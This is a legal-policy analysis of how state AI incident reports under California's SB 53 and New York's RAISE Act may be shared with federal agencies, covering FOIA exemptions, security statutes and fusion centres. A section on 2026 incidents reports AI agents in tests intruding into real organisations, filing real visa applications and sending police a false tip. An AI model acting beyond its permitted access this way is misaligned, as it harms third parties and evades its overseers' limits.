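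Proving any of this requires evidence from the developer. Courts have rejected unsworn letters from companies and an agency's impressions of how an industry treats its data. They have given weight to confidentiality markings, nondisclosure agreements and limits on who inside the company can read a document. A developer that wants a federal agency to keep its report confidential should therefore mark the report as confidential before filing it with the state, and expect to give the agency a sworn statement later.

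### The Trade Secrets Act and notice before release

FOIA's exemptions generally allow but do not require an agency to withhold a record. A federal official who wanted to publicise a developer's failure could therefore release an exempt report unless another law prohibited it.

For business information, the law that restricts disclosure is usually the Trade Secrets Act. It makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose, without legal authority, a company's trade secrets or information about its "processes, operations, style of work, or apparatus". The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and the employee must be fired.

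The D.C. Circuit has held that the Trade Secrets Act covers at least everything in FOIA's Exemption 4, so in effect an agency must withhold any business information that the exemption lets it withhold. The act may no longer cover everything in the exemption, because *Argus Leader* widened the exemption without changing the act. The Ninth Circuit declined to decide in 2022 whether it still does.

The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that a company cannot sue under the Trade Secrets Act itself. The company can still ask a court to block a release that would violate the act, which is called a reverse FOIA suit.

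To sue in time to block a release, the developer has to know that the release is coming. A 1987 executive order requires federal agencies to notify the "submitter" of confidential commercial information before releasing it and to consider the submitter's objections. The term expressly includes state governments, so an agency could notify Cal OES and leave the developer uninformed. Justice Department regulations, which apply to the FBI, are more helpful to the developer because they also cover anyone who provided the information indirectly.

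Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires the state to pass on such a notice. A state office could solve the problem by including the developer's contact details in its cover letter and asking the agency to notify both the office and the developer.

### Law enforcement records and confidential sources

Exemption 7 can protect facts that have no commercial value. It covers records that an agency has compiled for law enforcement purposes, if release would cause one of six kinds of harm. The Supreme Court held in *John Doe Agency v. John Doe Corp.* (1989) that a document can qualify even if its author had some other purpose, so an incident report could qualify once the FBI gathered it for an investigation.

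During the investigation, the FBI could usually withhold the report on the ground that release would interfere with enforcement proceedings. That protection normally ends when the case closes, but FOIA's privacy exemptions would usually allow the FBI to remove the names of victims and employees even after that.

Exemption 7(D), which protects confidential sources, lasts longer. It always protects a source's identity. In a criminal or national security investigation, it also protects everything the source provided. The statute lists state agencies as possible sources, and the Department of Justice's guide cites cases in which courts also accepted state employees and people who informed on their employers. The exemption could therefore cover both Cal OES and a whistleblower whose report the California Attorney General forwarded.

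The FBI cannot assume that a source spoke in confidence, even when the source is another law enforcement agency. *Landano* requires evidence that the source expected the FBI to disclose the information only as far as law enforcement required. Courts can infer that expectation from the circumstances, but an express promise is far easier to prove, and the Ninth Circuit has called such a promise "virtually unassailable".

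Courts also do not weigh Exemption 7(D) against the public's interest in disclosure. If the FBI promised Cal OES confidentiality before receiving a report for a criminal investigation, it could probably withhold the whole document, including the short statement that Exemption 4 might not protect. CISA could not normally make the same claim for its own copy, because it does not conduct criminal investigations.

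### Classified information

Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. An official with classification authority could classify a forwarded report if it fell into a recognised category, such as weapons of mass destruction, and its release could be expected to damage national security. A report that a foreign intelligence service may have stolen a model's weights might qualify.

If a forwarded report were classified, Cal OES would keep its own copy of the original, but staff without security clearances could not read what the FBI had added. They might have forwarded the report to learn whether other developers were at risk, and then be unable to find out.

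### Federal statutes that protect security information

Three federal statutes give extra protection to security information that reaches the government. Each qualifies under Exemption 3, so an agency must withhold protected material from the public. Congress designed the statutes mainly for companies, and a report forwarded by a state fits some of them better than others.

| | Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | Protected critical infrastructure information (PCII) | CIRCIA |
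|---|---|---|---|
| Who must submit | Nobody | Nobody | Larger infrastructure organisations and some smaller ones, once the rule takes effect |
| What it covers | Technical information about cyber threats and defences | Non-public information about the security of critical infrastructure | Reports of significant cyber incidents and ransom payments |
| Report relayed by a state | Technical parts probably qualify | May qualify, with the required statement | Probably does not qualify |
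| Use for regulation | Mostly barred | Barred without the submitter's consent | Mostly barred |
| Use for prosecution | Listed crimes | Allowed | Listed crimes and crimes arising from the incident |
| Position on December 5, 2026 | In force until December 11 | In force | Final rule awaiting White House approval |

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act allows any "non-Federal entity", which it defines to include state governments, to share cyber threat indicators with the federal government. A threat indicator can describe how an attacker got into a system, a weakness in its security or what the attacker took. Much of a report about stolen model weights could qualify, but a report that a chatbot had helped someone make a pathogen probably could not, because nobody attacked a computer system.

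Before sharing an indicator, a state office must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. The act's protection from lawsuits is for private companies, so it would not normally cover Cal OES. But the material Cal OES sent would be exempt from FOIA, and no government could use it to regulate the lawful activities of the companies involved. Federal officials could still use it to prosecute hacking, espionage or trade secret theft.

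The act might also help California share internal-use risk summaries, which SB 53's sharing clause does not cover. The act permits sharing "notwithstanding any other provision of law" and overrides state laws that restrict it. If a summary described a specific security weakness, Cal OES could argue that federal law allowed it to send that passage to CISA. That argument is uncertain because in *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004), the Supreme Court was reluctant to read a federal law as freeing local governments from their own state's limits. The 2015 act names state governments more clearly than the law in that case did, but relying on the act alone would still be risky for Cal OES.

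The more immediate problem is that the act may soon expire. Its original term ended in 2025, and Congress has since alternated between short renewals and lapses, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). The House's version of the annual defence bill would extend the act for ten years, but the Senate's would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long extension to include limits on CISA that he says would protect free speech.

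Information shared before the act expires stays protected afterwards. California could benefit from that, but New York's reporting duty begins on January 1, after the act is due to expire. Unless Congress renews the act, it will not protect New York's first incident reports when the DFS office forwards them.

**The PCII programme** rests on a 2002 statute and protects information that people voluntarily give to the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA. Mascellino reports that CISA still offers this protection to organisations that voluntarily report cyber incidents. Under the statute, whether a report is voluntary depends only on whether the federal agency receiving it used a legal power to compel it. On that wording, a report to CISA can count as voluntary even if California required the developer to write it.

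To receive the protection, the submitter must attach a statement claiming it, and the information must concern the security of critical infrastructure. A report of an attack on a water utility would easily qualify, but a report of a model's theft from an AI developer would be more debatable if the thieves had not used the model against any infrastructure.

If Cal OES submitted the report, the power to consent to other uses of it would probably belong to Cal OES, not the developer. A developer that wanted to keep that control could send CISA its own copy with the required statement. Neither submission would protect a copy that the FBI had obtained separately.

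CIRCIA would require covered organisations to report significant cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The proposed rule covers organisations above a size threshold in 16 infrastructure sectors, and others, such as hospitals, under criteria for their sector (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules*). A security executive estimated that the rule would cover 316,000 organisations. CISA missed an October 2025 deadline for the final rule, which went to the White House on October 1, 2026.

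Even if the rule took effect, it would do little to protect a report forwarded by a state. CIRCIA's limit on regulatory use applies to information the government obtained solely through reports made directly to CISA. If the rule covered a large AI developer, the developer would have to file its own report, and the state's copy would be a less protected duplicate. A regulator barred from using the developer's filing with CISA might then be able to use the same facts from California's copy.

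### One report of stolen weights, sent to three agencies

Suppose thieves use a contractor's account to steal a model's weights, then use the model to attack an electric utility. The resulting blackout injures several people. The developer reports to Cal OES how the thieves got in, names the contractor, and says the utility had not fixed a known weakness in its systems. Cal OES sends the report to the FBI, CISA and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) without asking any of them to promise confidentiality.

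| | FBI | CISA | FERC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main grounds for secrecy | Exemption 7 during the investigation; Exemption 4 for business information | Exemption 4 for business information | Exemption 4, and a special designation for sensitive grid information |
| Likely use | Finding and prosecuting the thieves | Warning other operators and helping the utility | Deciding whether the utility broke reliability standards |
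| Likely onward sharing | Prosecutors, other agencies and foreign police | Other federal agencies and, in edited form, infrastructure operators | The Department of Energy and the body that sets grid standards |

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act would reduce these differences while it remained in force. If Cal OES shared the report for a cybersecurity purpose, all three agencies would have to withhold its technical details from the public, and FERC generally could not use those details in an enforcement action against the utility. If the act had expired, FERC could use the sentence about the unrepaired weakness as evidence, and the utility might not know that the developer had written it.

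That gives Cal OES a reason to consider which agencies should get the report first. CISA and the FBI need it quickly to stop further attacks. FERC's enforcement staff can usually wait, and the utility may be more open with CISA's engineers if it does not expect a penalty to follow. A banking regulator could also use a report for enforcement, but public disclosure would be less of a concern because FOIA's Exemption 8 broadly protects records related to bank examinations.

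The report could still become public through a criminal trial. The Constitution requires prosecutors to give defendants evidence that favours the defence, and the contractor's lawyers would want a document suggesting that the developer's security was weak. A judge could restrict what the lawyers did with the report, but neither Cal OES nor the FBI could promise to keep it from them.

Neither state law prevents federal officials from using the report against the developer. Prosecutors could rely on it if it showed that the company had lied to federal investigators. A civil regulator with authority over the company could also use it, subject to the limits on threat indicators.

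### What a sharing agreement can add

Cal OES could have improved the developer's position by sending each agency a one-page letter requesting an express assurance of confidentiality. That assurance would strengthen the claim under Exemption 4. If the FBI gave it before receiving the report, it would also support the broader protection for confidential sources. The letter to CISA could include the PCII statement, and all three letters could identify the technical details and give a cybersecurity purpose for sharing them.

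An agreement can also cover matters that FOIA does not. The agency could agree to limit the report to named staff, to ask before passing it on, and to tell both the state and the developer about any public request for it. FERC could agree not to use the report in an enforcement action, although that promise might be hard to enforce in court.

The state could let a federal analyst read the most sensitive reports on the state's own system without keeping copies. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that documents an agency has a right to obtain, but has not obtained, are not agency records, so FOIA probably would not cover these reports. The analyst's notes would still be subject to FOIA, and an FBI agent who needed a report as evidence would eventually have to take a copy.

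If no FOIA exemption covers a forwarded report, the federal agency must release it, whatever it promised the state. The agency must also obey court orders, and FOIA's exemptions do not allow it to withhold information from Congress. A promise to destroy the report after an investigation may be unlawful, because records laws require federal agencies to get approval before destroying their files.

If an agency broke a promise of confidentiality, the state might have no practical way to obtain damages, and a court could not make a published report secret again. The state could stop sending that agency reports, but that would withhold warnings from officials who might need them. If a report contains details that would help someone repeat the attack, Cal OES or the DFS office would do better to remove those details before forwarding it and let the agency ask the developer for them.

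## How state and federal officials share such information in practice

There is no public record of California forwarding an incident report to a federal agency, and New York will not receive its first reports until 2027. California does have working channels to federal agencies through Cal-CSIC, the state centre whose web page hosts the reporting portal and whose members include the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. But in the best-known AI incidents of 2026, the companies dealt directly with federal agencies and with the organisations their models had affected. The California Attorney General's office did more afterwards than any other state office, and it relied on a subpoena rather than on reports filed under SB 53.

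### What California has published

Cal OES's portal page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, lists the documents that developers and the public can submit confidentially. It gives no procedure for ranking reports by urgency and no criteria for forwarding them to federal agencies. It does not mention a sharing agreement with any of those agencies, though Cal OES could have an unpublished one. Searches found no count of reports received or forwarded. SB 53 does not require Cal OES to announce a transfer, so it may have forwarded reports without the public knowing.

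More likely, Cal OES has had few or no incident reports to forward. At a hearing on August 10, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. She also said that no company met the law's thresholds when it passed, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). In her view, the law's definition of an incident leaves "gaping holes" in what the state can learn about serious attacks.

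Large developers must send Cal OES summaries of internal-use risk every three months, whether or not anything has gone wrong. If they have kept to that schedule since January, Cal OES should have received several summaries from each. Most of the confidential material it holds under SB 53 may therefore be these summaries, which the sharing clause does not cover.

### What the first annual report must reveal

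The public may learn a little more from Cal OES's first annual report, which is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the official list of reports that agencies owe the legislature. Under the section, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the office must anonymise and aggregate the incidents and leave out anything that would compromise public safety, national security, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

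Cal OES does not have to disclose how many reports it forwarded, which agencies received them or what those agencies promised. It can also leave out internal-use risk summaries and any public reports it chose not to review. Few companies build frontier models, so even an anonymised account of a single incident might identify the developer. A cautious office could therefore publish little more than a number. If that number is zero, readers will not know whether there were no qualifying incidents or developers failed to report them.

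The office could voluntarily disclose how many reports it sent to federal agencies without exposing anybody. Legislators can also ask in private. At the August hearing, Jacqui Irwin, who chairs the Assembly's select committee on cybersecurity, advised her colleagues to have Cal OES brief them in their offices. The sharing clause also lets Cal OES give the Legislature the incident reports themselves.

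### Cal-CSIC and its federal members

Government Code section 8586.5, which Counsel Stack also reproduces, governs Cal-CSIC. The centre must coordinate information sharing with federal agencies, among others. Its members include the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI, the Secret Service and the Coast Guard, as well as the Highway Patrol, the Attorney General's office, the state's public universities and an association of utilities. These members staff the centre's incident response team, which helps police with criminal investigations.

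An FBI representative may therefore already work with the people who receive incident reports. But a seat at Cal-CSIC does not entitle a member to read those reports, because SB 53 leaves that decision to Cal OES. Showing a report to the FBI's representative counts as sharing it with the federal government, so Cal OES must first consider the four risks in the sharing clause. Showing a report to the utilities association's representative could waive the public records exemption, because that person may not count as a government official.

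Section 8586.5 gives Cal-CSIC a separate power to share. The centre must work closely with the Department of Homeland Security's national cyber operations centre, now part of CISA, "including sharing cyber threat information" that it receives from private companies. This power could cover documents that SB 53's sharing clause does not, such as a developer's voluntary letter about a break-in that hurt nobody. It could also cover the parts of Cal OES's own analysis of an attack that pass on what companies told the centre.

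California's privacy law lets an agency send personal information to a federal body when state law requires it, but SB 53 only permits forwarding. Cal OES could argue that the word "shall" in section 8586.5 requires it to share cyber threat information, including personal details, with CISA. It would still have to remove the details that CISA did not need, because the section also requires Cal-CSIC to protect individuals' privacy.

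The argument is weaker for internal-use risk summaries. Section 8586.5 requires the centre to preserve "business confidentiality" when it shares information, and SB 53, the later and more specific law, limits access to the summaries to people who need to know. Cal OES would have a reasonable case for sending CISA a passage that described a weakness hackers could exploit. It would have almost no case for sending the whole summary, or a passage about biological weapons, which is not cyber threat information.

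Another part of the same section could block a transfer. By January 1, 2027, Cal-CSIC must write a California AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, a set of procedures for exchanging threat information with the AI industry. Companies that sell AI services to the state will have to report threats to those services, and other companies may be able to do so voluntarily. "Notwithstanding any other law", only approved state employees and contractors may receive threat indicators or defensive measures that a company shares under the playbook, and the FBI's representative at Cal-CSIC is not a state employee or contractor.

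A developer that sells to the state could describe the same attack twice, once under the playbook and once in an incident report. It might argue that the playbook rule restricts sharing the facts in both documents. The better reading is that the rule covers only the playbook submission, since otherwise a company could prevent the state from forwarding any report about a cyberattack by first reporting the attack under the playbook. But staff who added details from the playbook submission to an incident report before sending it to the FBI would probably break the law, so Cal OES will need to store the two kinds of document separately.

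### Fusion centres and terrorism task forces

Fusion centres are offices where state, local and federal officials pool information about threats. States set them up after the attacks of September 11, 2001, mainly to prevent terrorism, and many now deal with all kinds of crime. California has at least six, according to *SB 1095 (Pérez)* (2026), the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of a bill to regulate them. The main one is the State Threat Assessment Center, which the Highway Patrol, Cal OES and the state Department of Justice run together. Another is in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

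The federal government gives these centres staff, security clearances and connections to its systems. Information can also flow back to the state, because California law treats Cal OES as a law enforcement organisation for the purpose of receiving criminal intelligence.

An incident report could lawfully go to the State Threat Assessment Center, since state agencies run it. SB 53 less clearly permits sharing with the regional centres, because local police and sheriffs help run them and the sharing clause does not mention either group. Cal OES could give a report to a federal officer working at the San Francisco centre, but it has no express permission to put the report into a system that local police can read. New York's broader phrase, "other governmental entities", would cover local police and sheriffs.

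Federal rules also generally bar police from storing criminal intelligence about a person in a federally funded database unless they reasonably suspect that the person is involved in crime. A report that a user asked a model for help with a nerve agent might meet that standard, but a report that an AI agent escaped from a test would rarely justify a file on the engineer who ran the test.

A joint terrorism task force is an FBI-led investigative team that includes state and local officers. It would suit a report about a suspected terrorist, and the FBI's cyber task forces would suit one about stolen model weights. Since the FBI is in charge, giving a report to a state trooper on one of these teams amounts in practice to giving it to the FBI. The trooper may be unable to tell Cal OES what happened next, because the FBI controls what task force members share with their own agencies.

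A two-year US Senate inquiry found in 2012 that fusion centres had produced little useful intelligence for federal counterterrorism work. Its staff reviewed 610 draft intelligence reports from the centres, 188 of which the Department of Homeland Security had declined to publish. The Brennan Center, a legal research group, concluded in 2022 that the centres had produced flawed analysis and monitored lawful protest, with little oversight. It also cited a 2020 breach in which hackers took hundreds of thousands of sensitive records from a contractor.

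Federal auditors were less harsh but found related problems. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2013 that fusion centres, terrorism task forces and similar bodies often duplicated one another's analysis. In 2017, three federal inspectors general found that officials were committed to sharing counterterrorism information, but that unpredictable federal support made it hard for fusion centres to maintain their work or improve it. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general also found that the number of threat indicators shared through CISA's automated system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022.

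None of these reviews looked at AI incidents, and most are several years old. But AI incident reports are rare, technical and commercially sensitive, so sending them through a system built to circulate large numbers of bulletins would help little and would create more copies to protect. Cal OES would usually do better to contact a particular FBI or CISA official.

SB 1095, the bill that the Senate committee analysed, would have restricted these channels further. The April 2026 version would have barred fusion centres from helping with immigration enforcement without a judicial warrant or court order, and required yearly disclosure of their written agreements with federal agencies. It would also have declared all records related to fusion centres to be public records. SB 53's exemption would probably still have protected an incident report held at a centre, because a public record can be exempt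 from disclosure, but the clause would have given requesters a new argument for releasing the report.

### New York's channels

New York has comparable bodies. The State Police run its main fusion centre, the New York State Intelligence Center, and a Joint Security Operations Center in Brooklyn has brought state and city cybersecurity staff together since 2022. A 2025 law requires local governments to report cyber incidents to the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services within 72 hours. The DFS office will be free to use any of these channels, but the RAISE Act does not require it to.

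Its parent department has more relevant experience. Under the DFS cybersecurity regulation, banks, insurers and other licensed companies must report serious cyber incidents through an online portal within 72 hours, and extortion payments within 24 hours. They must then answer the department's questions and keep their reports up to date. The RAISE Act will permit AI developers to amend their reports but will not require them to do so.

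DFS has used reports of this kind to judge how far a problem has spread. After Russian hackers compromised software from SolarWinds in 2020, the department asked the firms it regulates whether they were affected and published general findings the following spring. The regulation preserves existing exemptions from public disclosure, but it does not specify when DFS will pass a notice to a federal agency.

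New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) supervises state-chartered banks alongside the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and the agencies routinely share confidential information under established rules. DFS staff will therefore know whom to call if a frontier model causes an incident at a bank. But those rules protect information about bank supervision, so they may not cover a report from an AI developer that DFS does not license. If they don't, DFS would have to rely on the RAISE Act's sharing clause and ask the federal agency for a separate promise of confidentiality.

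The DFS office will also have to interpret the reports it receives. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang 2026) argues that reporting will be unreliable until there are standards for describing and analysing AI incidents. The paper adds that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and it recommends systems that make filing less burdensome. The department's existing portal could be a starting point. Federal agencies would also find the office's reports easier to use if it adopted the same terms they do.

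### What a telephone call can do

Officials often exchange information informally. A Cal OES analyst can tell an FBI agent by phone that a developer has reported a theft of model weights, and the agent can question the developer the same afternoon. The sharing clause supports that call, because it allows Cal OES to send the agent the whole report.

A state official can prompt a federal inquiry with a call that reveals almost nothing about a confidential report. Suppose an analyst at Cal OES is worried by an internal-use risk summary but has no clear authority to send it to a federal agency. The analyst could suggest that the FBI ask the company about its internal testing, without describing the summary. The FBI could then request the document from the company or ask prosecutors to seek a subpoena. This is probably the safest way for Cal OES to act on a summary it cannot forward. If the analyst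 hinted at the contents, that would disclose part of the document, and the limits on sharing it would apply.

An FBI agent's notes of an informal call with a state official are federal records, so FOIA covers them. If someone later requests the notes, a spoken promise of confidentiality can help the FBI withhold them, but the FBI may have to prove the promise years afterwards, when the people on the call have left their jobs. California's exception for confidential transfers also requires readers to be authorised in writing, which a telephone call cannot do. An individual agent cannot bind a prosecutor or another agency that later obtains the information.

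The person making the call also needs authority to share the information. Both sharing clauses give that decision to an office, so an employee who calls the FBI after a supervisor has decided against it is acting without the office's authority. A short note after each call, recording who spoke, what they disclosed and what the federal official promised, would prevent most of these problems.

### What happened in the incidents of 2026

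The year's publicised incidents show how information reached federal officials when no state office forwarded it.

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's test intrusions | Visa applications | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When | July | Disclosed from July 30 | May and August | July |
| Whom the company told | Hugging Face, US and UK government AI institutes, the European Commission | The organisations affected and its partners | The US government | The police, in early October |
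| Critical safety incident? | No, according to the state | Apparently not | Apparently not | Apparently not |
| Known role of a state office | Investigation, subpoena and lawsuit by California's Attorney General | None | None | None |

OpenAI's John Lindsay told the August hearing that after the intrusions during security tests, the company had stopped the tests, contacted Hugging Face and hired outside investigators. He said it had also begun sharing what it learned about safe testing with the American and British government AI institutes. Lindsay did not mention a report to Cal OES, and declined to say whether the event was legally a loss of control until OpenAI had finished its investigation. Pho reports, however, that the state said the break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

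After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its test logs and found three more intrusions. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at the company, told the same hearing that its models had not escaped from anything. An outside evaluator had left the internet connection open, although the model had been told it had no access. The model then broke into three real organisations whose names resembled those of the test's fictional targets.

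Anthropic's later review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), covered four cases and found no attempt at concealment. The cases are therefore hard to fit into the deception part of the state definition, the only part that does not require harm. Guru also said that one of the models was not a frontier model. Anthropic would have had no duty to report an incident involving that model even if someone had died.

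In a test, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Hoefer recounts that the model filed 20 incomplete applications across May and August, that the department processed none of them, and that Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. A state report would have added little, since the affected agency was federal and had already heard from the company.

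In July, another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip through a website about unsolved murders, and the police marked it as spam, according to *Fortune*'s *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). Anthropic did not detect the tip until late September and told the department in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months.

Shorter state deadlines would not have prevented most of that delay, because they start only when the developer learns of an incident. Even if the tip had concerned a critical safety incident and Anthropic had reported it to Cal OES, the sharing clause would not have let the office warn the victim directly, because a city police department in Pennsylvania is neither part of the federal government nor a California state agency. Cal OES would have had to alert the FBI and ask it to pass on the warning.

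### The Attorney General's investigation

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI in September after the Hugging Face attack and had subpoenaed the company by October 2. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* notes that the subpoena came a day after reports that the FTC was likely to escalate its own inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. State and federal officials were therefore seeking information about some of the same companies at the same time.

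Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, accusing it in the complaint of withholding "the full universe of incidents known to the company". *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges the company answered the Attorney General's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta now calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". No court has ruled on these allegations, but they suggest that the Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, had not obtained a full account of the summer's events through the law's reporting system.

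Documents that OpenAI produced under subpoena are not incident reports, so SB 53's sharing clause does not cover them. They fall under Government Code section 11180.5, which lets the Attorney General disclose material from this kind of investigation to a federal agency that agrees to keep it confidential to the extent that state law requires. Bonta would therefore need that agreement from the FTC before giving it these documents, though SB 53 does not require one for incident reports. Johnson does not mention any exchange of documents between the two offices.

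### Plans to widen reporting

State officials want more incidents reported. In September, Newsom ordered two agencies, including Cal OES, to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Legislators pressed AI executives about the same problem at an oversight hearing on October 27. Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package of bills in the next session (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*).

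The recommendations came out on November 18. The Governor of California's announcement lists wider incident reporting, baseline safety standards, independent testing, and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The list does not include a new threshold or forwarding reports to federal agencies. A shutdown power would still give Cal OES a stronger reason to talk to federal agencies, because an official deciding whether to stop a model would want to know what the FBI and CISA had learned about it.

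If legislators create a separate category of reportable incident, such as near-misses, they will need to amend the sharing clause to cover it. Broadening the definition of a critical safety incident would instead widen the clause automatically. Legislators left internal-use risk summaries out of the clause in 2025, and could leave out the new reports too.

Wider reporting would also make sorting the reports harder. An office that receives two reports a year can discuss each with the FBI, but it would need rules for choosing which to raise if it received hundreds. The Carnegie Endowment's November report, by Ziosi and colleagues, raises this problem but also recommends that the state ensure government receives enough information about serious incidents. The report's summary does not specify which federal agency should receive which reports.

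The paper's ideas have a fair chance of reaching the people who will make that choice. Michael Chen, who co-wrote it, now works at Cal OES, and the advisory group included Mark Ghilarducci, a former Cal OES director. A workable procedure could be short. Cal OES could name an official to read each report the day it arrives, list a contact at each federal agency, and decide in advance which facts justify a call before anyone has verified the report.

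### Relations between Sacramento and Washington

California and the federal government are publicly at odds. In November Newsom accused the federal government of a "reckless failure" to oversee AI and said Trump had left regulation to the companies. Trump had dismissed calls to slow AI development as a "conspiracy", Kuang reports, and his administration had already tried to displace state AI laws by executive order. The dispute over immigration enforcement has also made some California legislators wary of giving federal agencies any access to state information.

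Federal budget cuts could do more practical damage. In August, Newsom created an AI Cyber Defense Program inside Cal-CSIC. The announcement, *Governor Newsom announces new AI cyber defense program* (Governor of California, 2026), says that the federal administration's proposed 2027 budget would cut CISA by about $707 million, or roughly 30%, reducing its capacity for field support and incident response. If Congress approved the cut, Cal OES might have a legal right to send CISA a report but find fewer people there to act on it.

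In late 2025, the federal government also stopped funding the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which monitors threats for state and local governments. An earlier version of Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* offered California's public bodies free MS-ISAC membership at the state's expense. MS-ISAC can spread a general warning quickly, but Cal OES should not send it an incident report. Because a private nonprofit runs MS-ISAC, it is not among the recipients SB 53 names, and sharing a report with its staff could waive the public records exemption.

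Officials keep their legal authority despite political hostility. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security remain members of Cal-CSIC by statute, and an analyst there can still call a federal colleague about an attack. But the sharing clause leaves each decision to the state, and officials who distrust the White House may hesitate to send a report that its Super Intelligence Force could read. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, days after the first annual report is due, and the next governor's appointees will then make those decisions.

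## How other reporting systems share confidential material, and what it does to candour

State insurance and banking regulators routinely exchange companies' confidential filings with federal agencies, usually under laws that require the recipient to keep them confidential. California and New York left that condition out of their AI laws. The omission may affect reporting as well as secrecy, because a company may be less candid or file later if it expects an investigator or regulator to read its report.

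### Insurance

The states supervise most American insurers, and their regulators draft common rules through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). NAIC's *Insurance Data Security Model Law* (2017), a template for state legislatures, gives an insurer 72 hours to notify the state insurance commissioner after determining that a serious cybersecurity event has occurred. The notice covers 13 items, compared with four in an AI incident report. The 13 items include how the insurer discovered the event, what its internal review found and how it is fixing the problem.

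The model law lets the commissioner share this material with federal regulators and law enforcement if the recipient "agrees in writing" to keep it confidential. Iowa's version, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires the recipient to certify this in writing. Under the model law, sharing does not waive any legal privilege, and private litigants cannot subpoena the commissioner's copy of the sensitive items or use it as evidence.

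Those sensitive items are mainly the insurer's explanations, such as how the breach happened and who caused it. The protection does not cover the date of the event or the number of consumers affected. A commissioner can therefore tell the public how many people lost data without releasing the insurer's account of its own failings.

New York's insurance statute is stricter. *Cooperation with other regulatory agencies* (New York State Senate) requires the recipient to agree to keep the material confidential, have the legal authority to do so, and verify that authority in writing. An FBI agent might promise confidentiality that FOIA would not let the bureau maintain. If the bureau had to verify its authority, its lawyers would need to identify a FOIA exemption that applied before New York sent the file.

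That rule applies to the superintendent of the Department of Financial Services, which houses the new AI office. It covers only the superintendent's duties under the insurance law, so it will not govern AI incident reports. But the department's lawyers already know how to obtain such a promise, and the AI office could use the same wording.

Insurance regulators also give different documents different levels of protection. NAIC's *Insurance Data Security Model Law (#668) FAQs* compares notices of cyber events with an insurer's assessment of its own risks and solvency. The commissioner needs the insurer's consent to disclose certain information from the assessment, because it may reveal business plans that would help a competitor. The commissioner has more freedom to disclose that a breach occurred, because that fact is not a trade secret.

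An AI incident report resembles the notice and an internal-use risk summary resembles the assessment, which supports California's decision to treat the two differently. New York lets its office forward both on almost the same terms.

### Banking

Bank supervisors share information more often than insurance regulators do. Federal and state agencies take turns examining many state-chartered banks and exchange the results under standing agreements, so examiners do not have to negotiate confidentiality each time. The federal law that protects bank customers' records does not restrict the exchange of examination reports between supervisors, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bank Supervisory Agency Exception*.

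The recipient has less freedom to pass the material on. Under the statute published by GovInfo, antitrust authorities that receive data from a federal banking agency must keep it confidential and notify the agency in writing before disclosing it to a third party. A subsection reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Interagency data sharing* applies the same rules to examination reports that a state agency receives from a federal one. That subsection protects federal information held by states, so a state that wants similar control over an AI incident report it sends to a federal agency has to ask for it.

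Another federal statute protects confidential material that federal banking agencies and state insurance regulators share with each other. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a federal banking agency may not give a state insurance regulator confidential material unless the regulator agrees to keep it in confidence and to resist attempts to obtain it. The federal agency must also protect confidential material it receives from the state regulator. California and New York cannot impose that duty on the FBI or CISA, but Congress could include it in a frontier AI law.

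Banks also keep their legal privileges when they give information to supervisors. A company can normally refuse to reveal its lawyers' advice, but it may lose that right by showing the advice to the government. The law firm K&L Gates cites *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), in which the Ninth Circuit held that such a disclosure waives the privilege "as to the world at large". Mondaq's *CFPB Treatment of Privileged Information* quotes a federal law that makes an exception for information submitted to federal banking agencies and state bank supervisors. Lathrop GPM's *Protection for Privileged Information Disclosed to CFPB Clarified* describes a companion rule for federal agencies that share privileged information with each other.

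Neither AI law has an equivalent. A developer that voluntarily attached its lawyers' analysis to an incident report could lose the privilege as soon as it filed with Cal OES, even if Cal OES never forwarded the report. A rule that covered only forwarding would not prevent that loss. The developer could leave the analysis out, but the state might then lose the best available account of what happened.

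States differ in how well they protect bank examination records. *Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn't Work as Intended* contrasts Delaware, which protects them strictly, with Michigan, whose supreme court held in 1934 that a secrecy law did not prevent state officers from testifying about the records in court.

### What the AI laws leave out

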